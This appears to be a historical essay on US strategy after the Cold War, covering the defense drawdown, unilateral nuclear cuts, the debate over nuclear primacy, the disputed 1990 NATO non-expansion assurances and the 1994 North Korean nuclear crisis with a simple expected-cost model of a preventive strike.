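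The cuts began before anyone had a strategy for them. *The New Defense Strategy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that defense programs had been shrinking since 1986 and that by late 1989 Cheney conceded he might have to give up as much as $180 billion over six years. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, thought spending could fall by as much as half if the Soviet threat kept fading. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to decide how far the cuts could go before Congress did.

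Powell's answer was the Base Force, which would cut personnel by about a quarter and reduce the number of aircraft carriers and troops in Europe, but also set a minimum below which he said America "dare not go". The plan kept large deployments in Europe and East Asia, the ships and transport aircraft needed to fight far from home, and heavy spending on military research. In the version that Vesser circulated, the minimum included twelve carrier groups and a heavy division in South Korea. Bush outlined the plan in a speech on August 2, 1990, but it got little attention because Iraq invaded Kuwait that day.

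Les Aspin, Clinton's first secretary of defense, meant to go further. In his *Report on the Bottom-Up Review*, Aspin (1993) explains that he wanted to rethink the whole defense program from scratch because the Soviet collapse had changed what the country needed. But he ended up close to Powell. He concluded that American forces had to be able to fight and win two major regional wars, with allied help, at nearly the same time. His planners had Iraq and North Korea in mind. No other country could have fought even one such war on another continent. He wanted the capacity for two wars because a second aggressor might attack while American forces were busy with the first, and because a future enemy might turn out stronger than expected.

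By 2000 the United States had cut its active-duty troops by about 35 percent from the 1989 level, well beyond the quarter Powell had planned. Its military lead had still grown, because most other countries had cut faster. Brands puts the US share of world military spending in the late 1990s at roughly 35 to 40 percent. By most estimates, Russia's military budget had shrunk by more than four-fifths in a decade.

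Cheney presented defense cuts as a cheaper way for the United States to remain the leading power. He promised to cut more than a million military and civilian jobs and to bring defense spending down to its lowest share of national income since before Pearl Harbor. He wrote in 1993 that keeping the country's new position would take much smaller investments than winning it had taken, and much smaller than recovering it would take if the United States lost it.

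The drawdown is poor evidence of strategic restraint, which would have meant giving up some ability to act. Powell and Aspin both based their minimum force levels on what American superiority required, and the cuts left enough to overpower any likely opponent. But the cuts don't fit limitless ambition either, since a government that wanted the largest possible lead could have kept spending 5 percent of GDP while Russia collapsed. Most of the Democratic presidential candidates in 1992 wanted deeper cuts than Bush did, and Congress was also pressing for them. American taxpayers set the limit, and the United States had made no promise to other countries to keep it, so Washington was free to raise the budget again, as it did after 2001.

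### Disarming without a treaty

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are better evidence of restraint. On September 27, 1991, a month after the failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range and meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He took the strategic bombers off alert, along with about 45 percent of the launchers for intercontinental missiles. He invited Moscow to make similar cuts but didn't make his own depend on it. Gorbachev responded on October 5 with matching cuts to Soviet tactical weapons, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, extended them in January 1992.

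The United States chose this approach because it was fast. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START, had taken nine years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union would not last that long. Thousands of small tactical nuclear weapons were scattered across republics about to become independent countries. By January 1993, Cheney reported that Russia had given assurances that all the tactical weapons were back on Russian soil.

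In 1991 the United States moved first with no guarantee that the Soviet Union would reciprocate, and it deserves some credit for that. But it gave up little that it needed. NATO had kept nuclear artillery in Germany to stop a massive Soviet tank attack, which nobody expected any longer. In his draft of the same month, Shulsky had looked forward to relying less on nuclear weapons as better conventional ones arrived. A country with the best conventional forces in the world gains when both sides withdraw their nuclear weapons.

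The arrangement also shows that two governments can disarm without a credible commitment when each wants the result for its own reasons. But without a treaty there were no inspections, and when American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised, there was no agreed way to settle the matter.

The United States and Russia also cut their longer-range nuclear weapons, mostly by treaty. James Wirtz, a scholar at the Naval Postgraduate School, calculated that the cuts agreed by 2002, once complete, would remove about 80 percent of the two sides' strategic warheads deployed in the late 1980s. His figures appear in Lantis, Sauer and colleagues (2007), *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, an exchange about whether the two shrinking arsenals were still equally safe from attack.

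### Could the United States have won a nuclear war?

During the Cold War, each superpower had enough protected nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. This condition, mutual assured destruction (MAD), made starting a nuclear war suicidal. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that MAD was ending because the American arsenal had steadily improved while Russia's had decayed and China's was modernizing very slowly. They concluded that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", the ability to destroy an opponent's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike.

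Lieber and Press tested this with a simple model of an attack on Russia. Such models start from the chance *p* that a single warhead destroys its target, which depends on the warhead's accuracy, power and reliability and on how well the target is protected. If the attacker sends *n* warheads, the target survives with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that one warhead's failure does not make the next one's more likely. In their scenario the United States fires 2,890 weapons at 799 targets, or about 3.6 at each. If *p* is 0.8, three warheads per target would leave about six of the 799 targets standing, and four would leave about one. A single surviving missile could still destroy a city, so even an attack that destroyed almost every target might end in catastrophe.

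They wrote that a surprise attack on Russian forces at peacetime readiness would have a reasonable chance of success, but that an attack on alerted forces would probably fail.

Wirtz thought the model's result depended almost entirely on its assumptions. The model assumes that Russia's submarines are in port, its bombers are together on a few runways and its mobile missiles are in their garrisons. It also assumes that the United States readies its entire arsenal without anyone in Moscow noticing, and that Russia's early warning system fails to give its leaders time to fire back. Under those conditions, Wirtz said, Russia might as well have no nuclear weapons. In reality, he argued, even a remote chance of retaliation would deter all but the most reckless leaders.

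He also thought an American president would never have both the opportunity and a reason to attack. The Russian arsenal might be exposed in calm times, when no president would have a reason to strike it. In a crisis that gave a president a reason, Russia could protect some of its weapons by sending a few submarines to sea and moving some missiles out of their garrisons. A successful attack would kill or injure about 25 million Russians, judging by an earlier study of a larger strike. It would also use up almost the whole American arsenal, leaving the United States with fewer usable weapons than Britain, France, China or perhaps Israel.

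Lieber and Press replied that none of their critics had questioned their central finding, that the United States could carry out a disarming strike. That slightly overstates their case, since Wirtz had objected that their assumptions determined the result in advance. Their finding is best read as a claim about how exposed Russia had let its forces become in peacetime, and nobody in the exchange refuted that narrower claim.

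Tom Sauer of the University of Antwerp doubted that anyone in Washington had chosen nuclear primacy. Aspin wanted drastic nuclear cuts in 1993, Sauer wrote, but mid-level Pentagon officials and their supporters in Congress wore him down, and the advantage grew out of their resistance. Lieber and Press saw the advantage as part of a deliberate effort to stay ahead in every kind of military power. The 1992 drafts give some support to their view of the general aim, but they call for a smaller nuclear force that could survive and deter an attack, and the uncensored passages contain no plan to disarm Russia.

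The United States never tried such a strike. It also got little from being able to threaten one, because a threat that nobody expects a government to carry out gives it little bargaining power. Jeffrey Lantis of the College of Wooster pointed out that Iran and North Korea continued their nuclear programs even though the United States could have annihilated them.

The United States never attacked Russia, which counts against the most alarming version of Waltz's argument, that a state without a rival does whatever it can get away with. It is much weaker evidence of good character. American leaders could not know that a strike would work, they had no quarrel with Russia worth millions of deaths, and Sauer argued that the prospect of losing one major city would have been enough to stop them. Fear alone could have led a government to behave the same way. A real test of character would need a state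 that fully trusted its advantage and badly wanted to use it.

The two sides also disagreed about how Russia and China would respond. Sauer expected no significant response, arguing that neither country felt directly threatened and that a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack. Lieber and Press expected both to build more weapons and keep them at higher readiness. They cited Vladimir Putin's promise to raise defense spending and Russian anger at American missile defenses, which Washington was free to build after leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. China had between 80 and 130 warheads when Sauer wrote, and the Pentagon counted more than 600 by the mid-2020s. Most of that growth came more than a decade after the exchange, when China was richer and its relations with Washington were worse, so fear of an American first strike is only one possible cause. But Sauer's prediction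 was wrong about China, which did not accept the peacetime vulnerability that Lieber and Press described.

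## Was Moscow promised that NATO would not expand, and why did it expand?

Since the 1990s Russian officials have complained that the West broke a promise not to expand NATO, the American-led alliance whose members agree, in Article 5 of its treaty, to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The complaint goes back to a few conversations about Germany in February 1990, which led to an understanding that Washington and Moscow left unwritten, as they also did with the nuclear cuts of 1991. Historians now know most of what the speakers said, but they still disagree about which countries the words covered and whether the words bound anyone.

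### From February to September 1990

East Germany was collapsing that winter, and its first free election was due on March 18. Gorbachev had leverage over what came next because he had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany and the Soviet Union shared legal rights over Germany as a whole with the other victors of 1945. In late January, according to notes published by the Wilson Center, he told his advisers that nobody should count on a united Germany joining NATO, because Soviet troops there would prevent it.

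Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, looked for terms that might change Gorbachev's mind. In a speech at Tutzing, in Bavaria, on January 31, he proposed that NATO rule out any expansion toward the Soviet borders and keep East German territory outside its military structures after unification. A week later he explained the first proposal to the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd. Hurd (1990) reported in *Secretary of State's call on Herr Genscher* that Genscher meant other states as well as East Germany. Genscher told him the Russians needed some assurance that if Poland left the Warsaw Pact one day, it would not join NATO the next.

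James Baker, the American secretary of state, took a version of this to Moscow. On February 9 he told Gorbachev that if American forces stayed in a Germany that belonged to NATO, the alliance's jurisdiction and forces would not move "one inch to the east", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1990). The Soviet record, translated in the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker* (1990), is much the same. Near the end Baker asked whether Gorbachev would prefer an independent Germany outside NATO, without American troops, or a Germany inside NATO with a guarantee that the alliance would not expand east of its present line. Gorbachev said he would think it over, but that broadening the NATO zone was of course not acceptable. "We agree with that," Baker replied. Gorbachev also said he could not draw a conclusion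 yet, and in the American record he asks Baker not to press him for a "bottom line".

Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, raised the same idea that day with Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. Kryuchkov replied that even the parts Moscow liked would need guarantees, since the Americans had taught the Soviets the importance of verification in arms control. His answer appears in the National Security Archive's *NATO Expansion* (2017), a collection of documents with commentary.

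Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, met Gorbachev the next day, carrying two American letters that differed. Baker's repeated his "one inch" wording about NATO, while President Bush's mentioned only a "special military status" for East German territory. Bush's staff had realized that an alliance could not sensibly promise to defend half of a country, so Article 5 would have to cover all of Germany. What Kohl told Gorbachev was closer to Baker's letter. In the Soviet record, published as the National Security Archive's *From the One-on-One Conversation of M S Gorbachev with H Kohl* (1990), Kohl says that NATO should not expand its scope. *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (Kramer, 2009) compares this with the West German record, in which he says that NATO must not extend its sphere to the territory of "today's GDR" (East Germany). By Kohl's account, Gorbachev accepted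 at that meeting that the Germans would unify.

Bush held to his own formula from then on. The White House's *Meeting with Helmut Kohl, Chancellor of the Federal Republic of Germany* (1990) records him telling Kohl at Camp David on February 24 that the Soviets were in no position to dictate Germany's relationship with NATO. "We prevailed and they didn't," he said. Kohl guessed that Soviet consent might be "a matter of cash", and to a large extent it was. West Germany agreed to about 15 billion marks in grants and credit to cover the withdrawal of Soviet troops. In May, Baker brought Gorbachev nine assurances, among them a ban on German nuclear weapons, a transition period for the troops and a larger role for the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which included both blocs. None of the nine concerned NATO membership for other countries. Gorbachev consented to a united Germany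 in NATO in July.

The two Germanys and the four victors signed the *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1991) on September 12. Soviet troops were to leave the east by the end of 1994, and until they did, only German units outside NATO's command could be stationed there. After that, German units assigned to NATO could move in, but foreign forces and nuclear weapons could not be stationed or deployed there. A minute agreed at the last moment let the German government decide what "deployed" meant, provided it did so reasonably and with regard to the others' security. Article 6 preserved Germany's right to join alliances. The treaty has no clause about NATO expanding to Poland, Hungary or any other country.

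So the signatories dropped even the narrowest reading of Baker's formula. NATO's jurisdiction moved east to the Polish border under a document that the Soviet foreign minister signed.

### Which countries did the assurances cover?

Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian at Harvard, says the assurances covered only East Germany. In early February the Warsaw Pact still existed, Gorbachev expected it to survive, and no East European government was asking to join NATO. Hungary's foreign minister was the first official to suggest closer ties with NATO, and he did so on February 20, after both Moscow meetings. On this view, Gorbachev could not have sought a promise about Poland because he had not thought he might need one. Kramer's argument from context is strong, but when he quotes Gorbachev's remark about the NATO zone, he inserts "to the GDR" in brackets, which makes the quotation support his reading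 slightly more than the original words do.

The editors at the National Security Archive reply that Baker, a careful lawyer, never mentioned East Germany in the conversation. He in fact brought up its coming election more than once, but he didn't mention East Germany in the assurances themselves. The editors also collected a "cascade" of later assurances. Many of these are general promises to respect Soviet security and don't address who could join NATO. Fewer bear directly on NATO expansion.

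| Date | Speaker and audience | What he said | Territory he meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31, 1990 | Genscher, in public | NATO should rule out moving closer to the Soviet borders | Eastern Europe as well as East Germany |
| February 6, 1990 | Genscher to Hurd | Poland should not leave one alliance and join the other | Eastern Europe, explicitly |
| February 9, 1990 | Baker to Gorbachev | NATO would not move an inch to the east | Not stated; the subject was Germany |
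| February 10, 1990 | Kohl to Gorbachev | NATO should not expand its scope | East Germany in the German record; not stated in the Soviet one |
| March 1991 | John Major, the British prime minister, to the Soviet defense minister | "Nothing of the sort will happen" | Eastern Europe |
| July 1991 | Manfred Wörner, NATO's secretary-general, to Russian parliamentarians | He and the NATO Council opposed expansion | Eastern Europe |

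Genscher's talk with Hurd is hard to reconcile with Kramer's claim that NATO expansion beyond Germany was on nobody's agenda in any NATO capital. (The British volume that includes the talk came out in 2010, the year after Kramer's article.) But Genscher gave the Polish example to an ally, and neither record of February 9 shows Baker passing it on to Gorbachev. Gorbachev may have known of the wider idea anyway, since the Moscow press had covered the Tutzing speech. Major and Wörner did speak plainly about Eastern Europe to Soviet and Russian listeners, but only after the treaty was signed, so whatever they led Moscow to expect can't have persuaded it to let Germany into NATO.

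### Did the assurances bind anyone?

The assurances given to Moscow had no legal force. A Clinton-era State Department review, described in RealClearWorld's *Did the West Betray Russia on NATO Expansion?* (2009), found no legally binding prohibition on expansion. In a 2014 exchange in *Foreign Affairs*, Kramer and Sarotte agreed that nobody had made a formal pledge.

Scholars disagree about how much the informal statements should count. Mary Sarotte, a historian at Johns Hopkins, describes an offer that Baker floated, Kohl used to get Gorbachev's consent to unification, and Bush then withdrew. Gorbachev got nothing in writing. The political scientist Joshua Itzkowitz Shifrinson goes further in *Deal or No Deal?* (2016). He argues that diplomats routinely rely on unwritten understandings, and that American officials gave the Soviets informal assurances against expansion while keeping the possibility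 of expansion open. A Pentagon suggestion of October 1990 to leave NATO's door "ajar" for Eastern Europe fits this argument. But the State Department opposed the idea, and Bush's administration sided with the State Department, so it is hard to show that Bush was planning to enlarge the alliance while he reassured Gorbachev. He seems to have wanted to keep the option of expanding, which is a lesser offense, though the Soviets could reasonably resent it afterward.

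Both camps quote Gorbachev. In the mid-1990s he claimed that the West had promised not to expand NATO. In 2014 he told an interviewer that the topic "was not discussed at all", which The American Interest (2018) presents as a refutation of the whole story. In the same interview, though, he said enlargement violated the spirit of the assurances he had received in 1990. The two 2014 remarks are compatible if he meant that he had received no promise but had been encouraged to expect better, which is roughly Sarotte's account.

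Vladimir Putin's version is less careful. At Munich in 2007 he quoted Wörner as having guaranteed in May 1990 that NATO would place no army "outside of German territory". BAKS (2018), from the German government's security academy, examined the quotation. Wörner had spoken of the territory of the Federal Republic, which in May 1990 meant West Germany, so his guarantee concerned East Germany. Boris Yeltsin wrote to Clinton in September 1993 that the spirit of the 1990 treaty ruled out expanding NATO to the east. Just Security's claim that Yeltsin never raised a broken promise in public or with his American counterpart is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

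### Why the alliance grew

Bush left office without inviting any country to join NATO, and Clinton's advisers were at first reluctant too. In the 2014 exchange, Kramer calls the East European governments the driving force behind enlargement. They had reason to hurry, since Soviet troops had killed civilians in Lithuania in January 1991, and in October 1993 Yeltsin had tanks shell his parliament to end a standoff. That December, the ultranationalist Vladimir Zhirinovsky's party came first in the party-list vote for a new parliament. Václav Havel, the Czech president, had wanted to dissolve both NATO and the Warsaw Pact in early 1990, but by April 1993 he and Lech Wałęsa of Poland were pressing Clinton in person for membership.

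The Pentagon preferred the Partnership for Peace, a looser arrangement that offered joint exercises and planning to every former communist country, including Russia, but no Article 5 guarantee. Warren Christopher, Clinton's first secretary of state, described it to Yeltsin in October 1993 as a partnership for all rather than membership for some, and Yeltsin called the idea brilliant. Christopher added that NATO would look at membership in the longer term, but Yeltsin seems to have missed this or chosen to ignore it. In January 1994, with the partnership barely launched, Clinton said in Prague that the question was no longer whether NATO would take in new members but when and how.

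American domestic politics also favored enlargement. Republicans included it in the *Contract with America*, their program for the 1994 congressional elections, and won both houses. Many voters of Polish and other East European descent lived in Midwestern states that both parties needed, and two weeks before the 1996 election Clinton chose Detroit as the place to announce 1999 as the date for the first admissions. But he had committed himself to enlargement in Prague well before the Republicans won, so votes may explain the timetable better than the policy itself.

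William Perry, the secretary of defense, was working with Russia to dismantle nuclear weapons, including those Ukraine was giving up, and he wanted to postpone enlargement for several years. Clinton overruled him in December 1994, and Perry wrote in his memoir, *My Journey at the Nuclear Brink* (2015), that he considered resigning. George Kennan, who had devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union in the 1940s, opposed enlargement altogether. In the *New York Times* in February 1997, he predicted that it would be "the most fateful error of American policy in the entire post-cold-war era". He expected it to strengthen Russia's nationalists and militarists and damage its new democracy.

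Clinton tried to make enlargement tolerable to Moscow. In the Founding Act of May 1997, NATO and Russia set up a council in which Russia could speak but had no veto. The allies declared that they had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to put nuclear weapons on the territory of new members. They also pledged not to station substantial combat forces there permanently "in the current and foreseeable security environment", a condition that let them reconsider if circumstances changed. The act was a political declaration and was not legally binding. Two months earlier, at Helsinki, Clinton had refused Yeltsin's request for a private, spoken promise that no former Soviet republic would ever join.

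The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined NATO in March 1999. Seven more countries followed in 2004, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which Moscow had ruled until 1991. At the Bucharest summit in April 2008, George W. Bush wanted to put Ukraine and Georgia on the formal path to membership, but France and Germany refused. As a compromise, the allies gave the two countries no plan or date but declared that "these countries will become members of NATO". Chatham House calls this assurance ill-advised, since the two had no real prospect of joining without Moscow's consent. Russia invaded Georgia four months after the summit.

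### Did enlargement make Russia hostile?

Kennan's admirers can point to much that came true. Yeltsin warned of a "cold peace" as early as December 1994, and Russian liberals disliked enlargement almost as much as nationalists did. NATO, which Baker had described as becoming more political, was bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo within two weeks of admitting its first three new members. In February 2008 William Burns, the American ambassador in Moscow, warned Washington that Ukrainian membership was the brightest of red lines for the Russian elite, and not only for Putin. Washington still pushed for Ukrainian membership at the Bucharest summit two months later.

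Russia's military actions are harder to explain by a fear of attack. NATO protected the Baltic states with a handful of fighter aircraft in 2004, and American troop numbers in Europe kept falling for another decade. NATO stationed multinational battlegroups in its eastern member states only after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. When Finland joined in April 2023, NATO's land border with Russia more than doubled, but Moscow was then moving troops away from the Finnish border to fight in Ukraine.

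Changes inside Russia offer another explanation. Putin ended competitive elections at home, and protests over rigged votes brought down governments in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004, two countries he considered part of Russia's sphere. He could see those protests as a threat to his own rule, unrelated to where NATO put its troops. The crisis that led to the seizure of Crimea began over a trade agreement between Ukraine and the European Union, when Ukrainian law barred the country from joining any military alliance.

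The political scientist Kimberly Marten's *Reconsidering NATO Expansion* (2018) is a counterfactual analysis that examines whether relations with Russia would plausibly have been different if NATO had not enlarged in the 1990s and as much else as possible had stayed the same. Russia would still have lost its empire and its standing as a superpower, and it would still have faced American actions it resented, such as the Kosovo war and missile defense. Marten therefore doubts that forgoing enlargement would have saved the relationship. Her argument depends on how much of the history would really have stayed the same. If Poland had remained outside NATO, for instance, a Russian president might have had less to complain about, or he might have had a weaker neighbor to pressure. Nobody can test this, but anyone who treats enlargement as the sole cause of the breakdown has to answer her analysis.

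New members gained a good deal of security. Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine and keeps troops in Moldova against its government's wishes, but it has not invaded any NATO member. This may be partly because the alliance mostly admitted countries that Moscow cared about less. The Baltic states are the best evidence that membership itself also mattered. They were Soviet republics, two of them have large Russian-speaking minorities, and before they joined in 2004 they could not have defended themselves for long.

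In the Moscow Times' *Not One Inch* (2022), a piece on her book of that name, Sarotte asks how the American decision "interact[ed]" with Russian choices at the time. That seems a better question than which side was to blame. She thinks the Partnership for Peace was a workable alternative, and that the way NATO enlarged and the speed at which it did so were more harmful than enlargement itself. The evidence of harm is weakest for Poland and the Baltic states, whose accession Moscow protested and then tolerated. It is strongest for the Bucharest summit, where the allies alarmed Russia about Ukraine and Georgia without protecting either country.

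### Why the assurance lost its value

Even if Baker had meant his words in the widest sense and Gorbachev had heard them that way, they would have given Moscow little protection by 1995, for reasons that don't depend on anyone's honesty. A government keeps an inconvenient promise as long as breaking it would do the government more harm than good. In February 1990 the harm would have been great, because Gorbachev could keep his army in East Germany or refuse to give up his legal rights there, and either would have obstructed the unification that Bush and Kohl wanted. Washington also had almost nothing to gain from breaking the promise then, since no East European country was asking to join NATO.

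Both numbers then moved against Moscow. Gorbachev signed away the legal rights in 1990, and the last Russian soldiers left Germany in August 1994. Russian output fell by around 40 percent over the decade, so its government needed Western loans more than the West needed its goodwill. Meanwhile the Warsaw Pact dissolved and its former members began asking for protection, which raised *b*. Political scientists call this a commitment problem because the stronger side can't credibly promise to forgo what its greater strength will later let it take. Gorbachev had made an irreversible concession in return for good behavior that others could abandon at any time. Kryuchkov had seen this danger when he asked Gates for guarantees.

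Ikenberry's answer is that a leader who breaks its word loses cooperation from everyone else. That penalty hardly applied here. The East Europeans wanted NATO to expand despite Moscow's expectation that it would not, most allies came to agree, and only Russia felt cheated. Concern for its reputation restrains a strong state when the governments it depends on care about the promise. The United States needed Soviet consent in 1990 but no longer needed Moscow's in 1994.

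The clause about eastern Germany in the 1990 treaty suggests that a written ban on expansion might have helped. More than three decades later, NATO has not based foreign combat units or nuclear weapons there. When Germany opened a naval headquarters with multinational staff in Rostock in 2024, Russia protested that this broke the treaty, and Germany felt obliged to answer on the treaty's terms, saying that it was a German headquarters with foreign officers attached. Russia had a text to cite in that dispute, whereas Gorbachev had only a spoken remark about inches. But the clause was also easy to keep, since NATO had little need for foreign bases in eastern Germany once Poland had joined. A ban on new members would have been much harder to keep. It would also have signed away the right of Poles, Czechs and Hungarians, who had no seat at the talks, to choose their own alliances, a right that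 all the governments concerned had accepted in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975.

The Bucharest declaration's promise to admit Ukraine and Georgia was also weak. The allies published it in writing, but they set no date and did not commit to defending either country in the meantime. Both Moscow and Kyiv could see that the allies would lose nothing by leaving the promise unfulfilled, while honoring it would be a heavy burden.

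## Why did the United States bargain with North Korea in 1994 instead of striking?

In the spring of 1994, the Pentagon was preparing for a possible war in Korea. North Korea, which seemed to be building nuclear weapons, closely fitted Monteiro's description of a recalcitrant minor power. It had lost its main patron when the Soviet Union dissolved. China still had a defense treaty with it but had opened relations with South Korea in 1992, so Chinese help was doubtful. In Monteiro's theory, preventive war is the likely result of a dispute with such a state. American officials planned the opening strike but made a deal instead.

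### The missing plutonium

The dispute was over a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. It ran on natural uranium and produced plutonium in its fuel rods. A reprocessing plant can dissolve the used rods and separate out the plutonium for bombs. Froscher (2019), a retired CIA analyst, points out in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* that this type of fuel corrodes in storage ponds, so North Korea also had a civilian reason to reprocess it. So although American intelligence could work out what Yongbyon was able to produce, it could not work out what North Korea intended.

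In 1985 North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, but it did not admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until May 1992. It told them it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, but their samples did not match that account. American satellite images showed what looked like camouflaged waste sites, where further samples might have settled the question. North Korea refused access, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the treaty. In June, Washington persuaded it to suspend that decision. By November, Froscher writes, American intelligence agencies reportedly thought it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two weapons, though the State Department's analysts dissented.

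In May 1994 the reactor's operators began unloading its roughly 8,000 fuel rods. Froscher estimates that the rods held enough plutonium for four or five bombs, and Pentagon officials at the time thought about six. Inspectors could have used the rods to work out whether North Korea had secretly replaced the fuel in 1989, because a rod's composition shows how long it has been in the reactor, but they needed to know where each rod had sat. The operators mixed the rods up, and in early June the IAEA reported that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. The United States began seeking UN sanctions, which North Korean officials said they would treat as an act of war.

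### The strike and the war behind it

Defense Secretary Perry ordered a plan to bomb Yongbyon. According to The Daily Beast, it combined cruise missiles with F-117s and needed only a few days' notice. In *Three Crises with North Korea*, Ashton Carter (2003) told the Senate that he and his Pentagon colleagues had been confident the strike would destroy the reactor, entomb the plutonium without spreading radiation, and set the program back by many years. But the plan could not reach any plutonium that North Korea had separated earlier, because nobody outside the country knew where it was.

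Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and a strike might well have brought a bombardment or an invasion. American planners were sure they would win the war, but they expected enormous casualties and economic damage. The best-known figures come from Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, cited in *US foresaw a costly victory in war with NKorea in 1994* (Pennington, 2017). The Pentagon expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties, killed and wounded, in the first three months. Oberdorfer also writes that the war would have cost the United States more than $61 billion, and that General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea, expected up to a million deaths and a trillion dollars in economic damage. The Daily Beast cites Pentagon war games in which total casualties, military and civilian, always came to at least a million.

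These estimates measure different things, and forecasters had badly overestimated losses in the Gulf War three years earlier. There was less reason to expect a similar overestimate in Korea, because the fighting would have taken place in the suburbs of a huge city instead of an empty desert, and North Korean gunners could have done great damage without much skill.

Perry explained in a 2003 Frontline interview, *William Perry*, that he was willing to risk a war but not to start one. He kept the strike as a last resort in case sanctions failed. Dick Cheney, though hawkish, had also rejected the military option as defense secretary under George H. W. Bush, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2017).

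### Seoul and Tokyo

South Korea would have suffered most of the losses. In April 1994 its defense minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry that a new war would be "100 times worse" than the last one, in a conversation that the National Security Archive (2014) published. President Kim Young-sam told Clinton that he did not want to risk a war in which millions would die, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Jimmy Carter's North Korea trip*. Kim claimed in his memoir that he had stopped an air strike by warning Clinton over the telephone. The Cato Institute repeats this as fact, but his claim fits poorly with Perry's account that the strike was only a reserve option. Kim's opposition still mattered, because Perry thought the United States could not credibly threaten North Korea without South Korean agreement.

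Perry also wanted Japan's support, since American forces would depend on bases there. Japan had a weak minority government that summer, and its officials found they lacked clear legal authority to help American forces in a Korean war, even by clearing mines. Neither ally could have stopped American aircraft from striking from bases elsewhere, but Washington would have had great trouble fighting any war that followed without their help.

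On June 16 Perry briefed Clinton on three ways to reinforce the 37,000 American troops in South Korea. The Pentagon favored the middle option, which would send 10,000 more troops, additional aircraft and another carrier group. Perry argued that reinforcements would greatly reduce casualties if North Korea attacked. But they might also have provoked an attack, because American analysts believed North Korea had learned from the Gulf War never to let the United States finish a buildup. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, later compared the danger to 1914, when each side's precautions alarmed the other.

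Before Clinton decided, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to report that Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, would freeze its nuclear program in return for talks. Carter then announced the offer on CNN. He had gone as a private citizen, and History News Network's *The Part of Jimmy Carter's Legacy Everyone Wants to Forget* notes that the administration had given him no power to make agreements. Perry credits the outcome to diplomacy backed by a threat of force. The threat may have helped, but North Korea had been asking for new reactors since 1993, so the chance to get them may have mattered as much.

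### When is a preventive strike worth it?

Let *q* be the chance that a program produces weapons if other countries leave it alone, *s* the chance that a strike stops it, *L* the loss if it succeeds, and *C* the expected cost of the war that a strike might start. Doing nothing has an expected loss of *q* × *L*. A strike reduces this to *q* × (1 − *s*) × *L* but adds *C*. So a strike is better than doing nothing only when

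*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a strike had an even chance of starting a war with one million casualties, the Pentagon's minimum estimate. Then *C* is 500,000. All the numbers except the Pentagon's are invented. Let *q* be 0.8 and *s* be 0.6, and suppose North Korean nuclear weapons would add a 10 percent chance of a later war with five million casualties, so that *L* is also 500,000. The left side is then 240,000, less than half of *C*. Even if the strike were certain to work, the left side would be only 400,000. With *s* at 0.6, the added chance of a later war would have to exceed about 21 percent before a strike made sense.

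A deal is a third option. If it lowers the chance of weapons from *q* to *r* and costs *D*, its expected loss is *r* × *L* + *D*.

| Option | Calculation | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 × 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Strike | 0.8 × 0.4 × 500,000 + 500,000 | 660,000 |
| Deal that lowers the chance of weapons to 0.6 | 0.6 × 500,000 | 300,000, plus the price of the deal |

In this example, even a deal that will probably fail is the best choice if *D* is small enough. *D* includes more than money, since rewarding a government that agrees to stop breaking the rules may encourage others to break them. A deal that only delays the program can also be worthwhile, as long as the plutonium stays where inspectors can see it and bombs can reach it, so that a strike remains possible later.

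The answer also changes with whose casualties a government counts. If Clinton had considered only the estimate of 52,000 American casualties, *C* would have been 26,000, and an expected loss of about 54,000 Americans from a nuclear-armed North Korea would have justified a strike. South Korea's objections therefore did more than complicate the planning, because they made it harder for Washington to leave South Korean lives out of the sum. (The second President Bush expected a far smaller *C* when he invaded Iraq.)

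### The terms of the Agreed Framework

Kim Il Sung died in July, but the talks continued under his son, Kim Jong Il, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on October 21, 1994. The agreement froze North Korea's working reactor, its reprocessing plant and two much larger reactors under construction, according to KEDO, the consortium that the United States set up to carry out its side of the deal. In exchange, North Korea would get two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs, and heavy oil until the first one was running. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the reactors would cost about $4 billion, most of it from South Korea and Japan.

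| Stage | United States and partners | North Korea | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | Begin oil deliveries, reduce trade barriers | Freeze the plants within one month | The freeze took effect; Washington kept most of its trade sanctions until 2000 |
| Until the first new reactor was ready | Supply oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year | Keep the freeze and store the fuel rods under inspection | Oil often came late; the freeze lasted until December 2002 |
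| Before delivery of key nuclear parts | Build a significant portion of the project | Account fully for its past plutonium | The two sides never got this far |
| Completion, with a target date of 2003 | Finish both reactors | Dismantle the old plants | The two sides never got this far |

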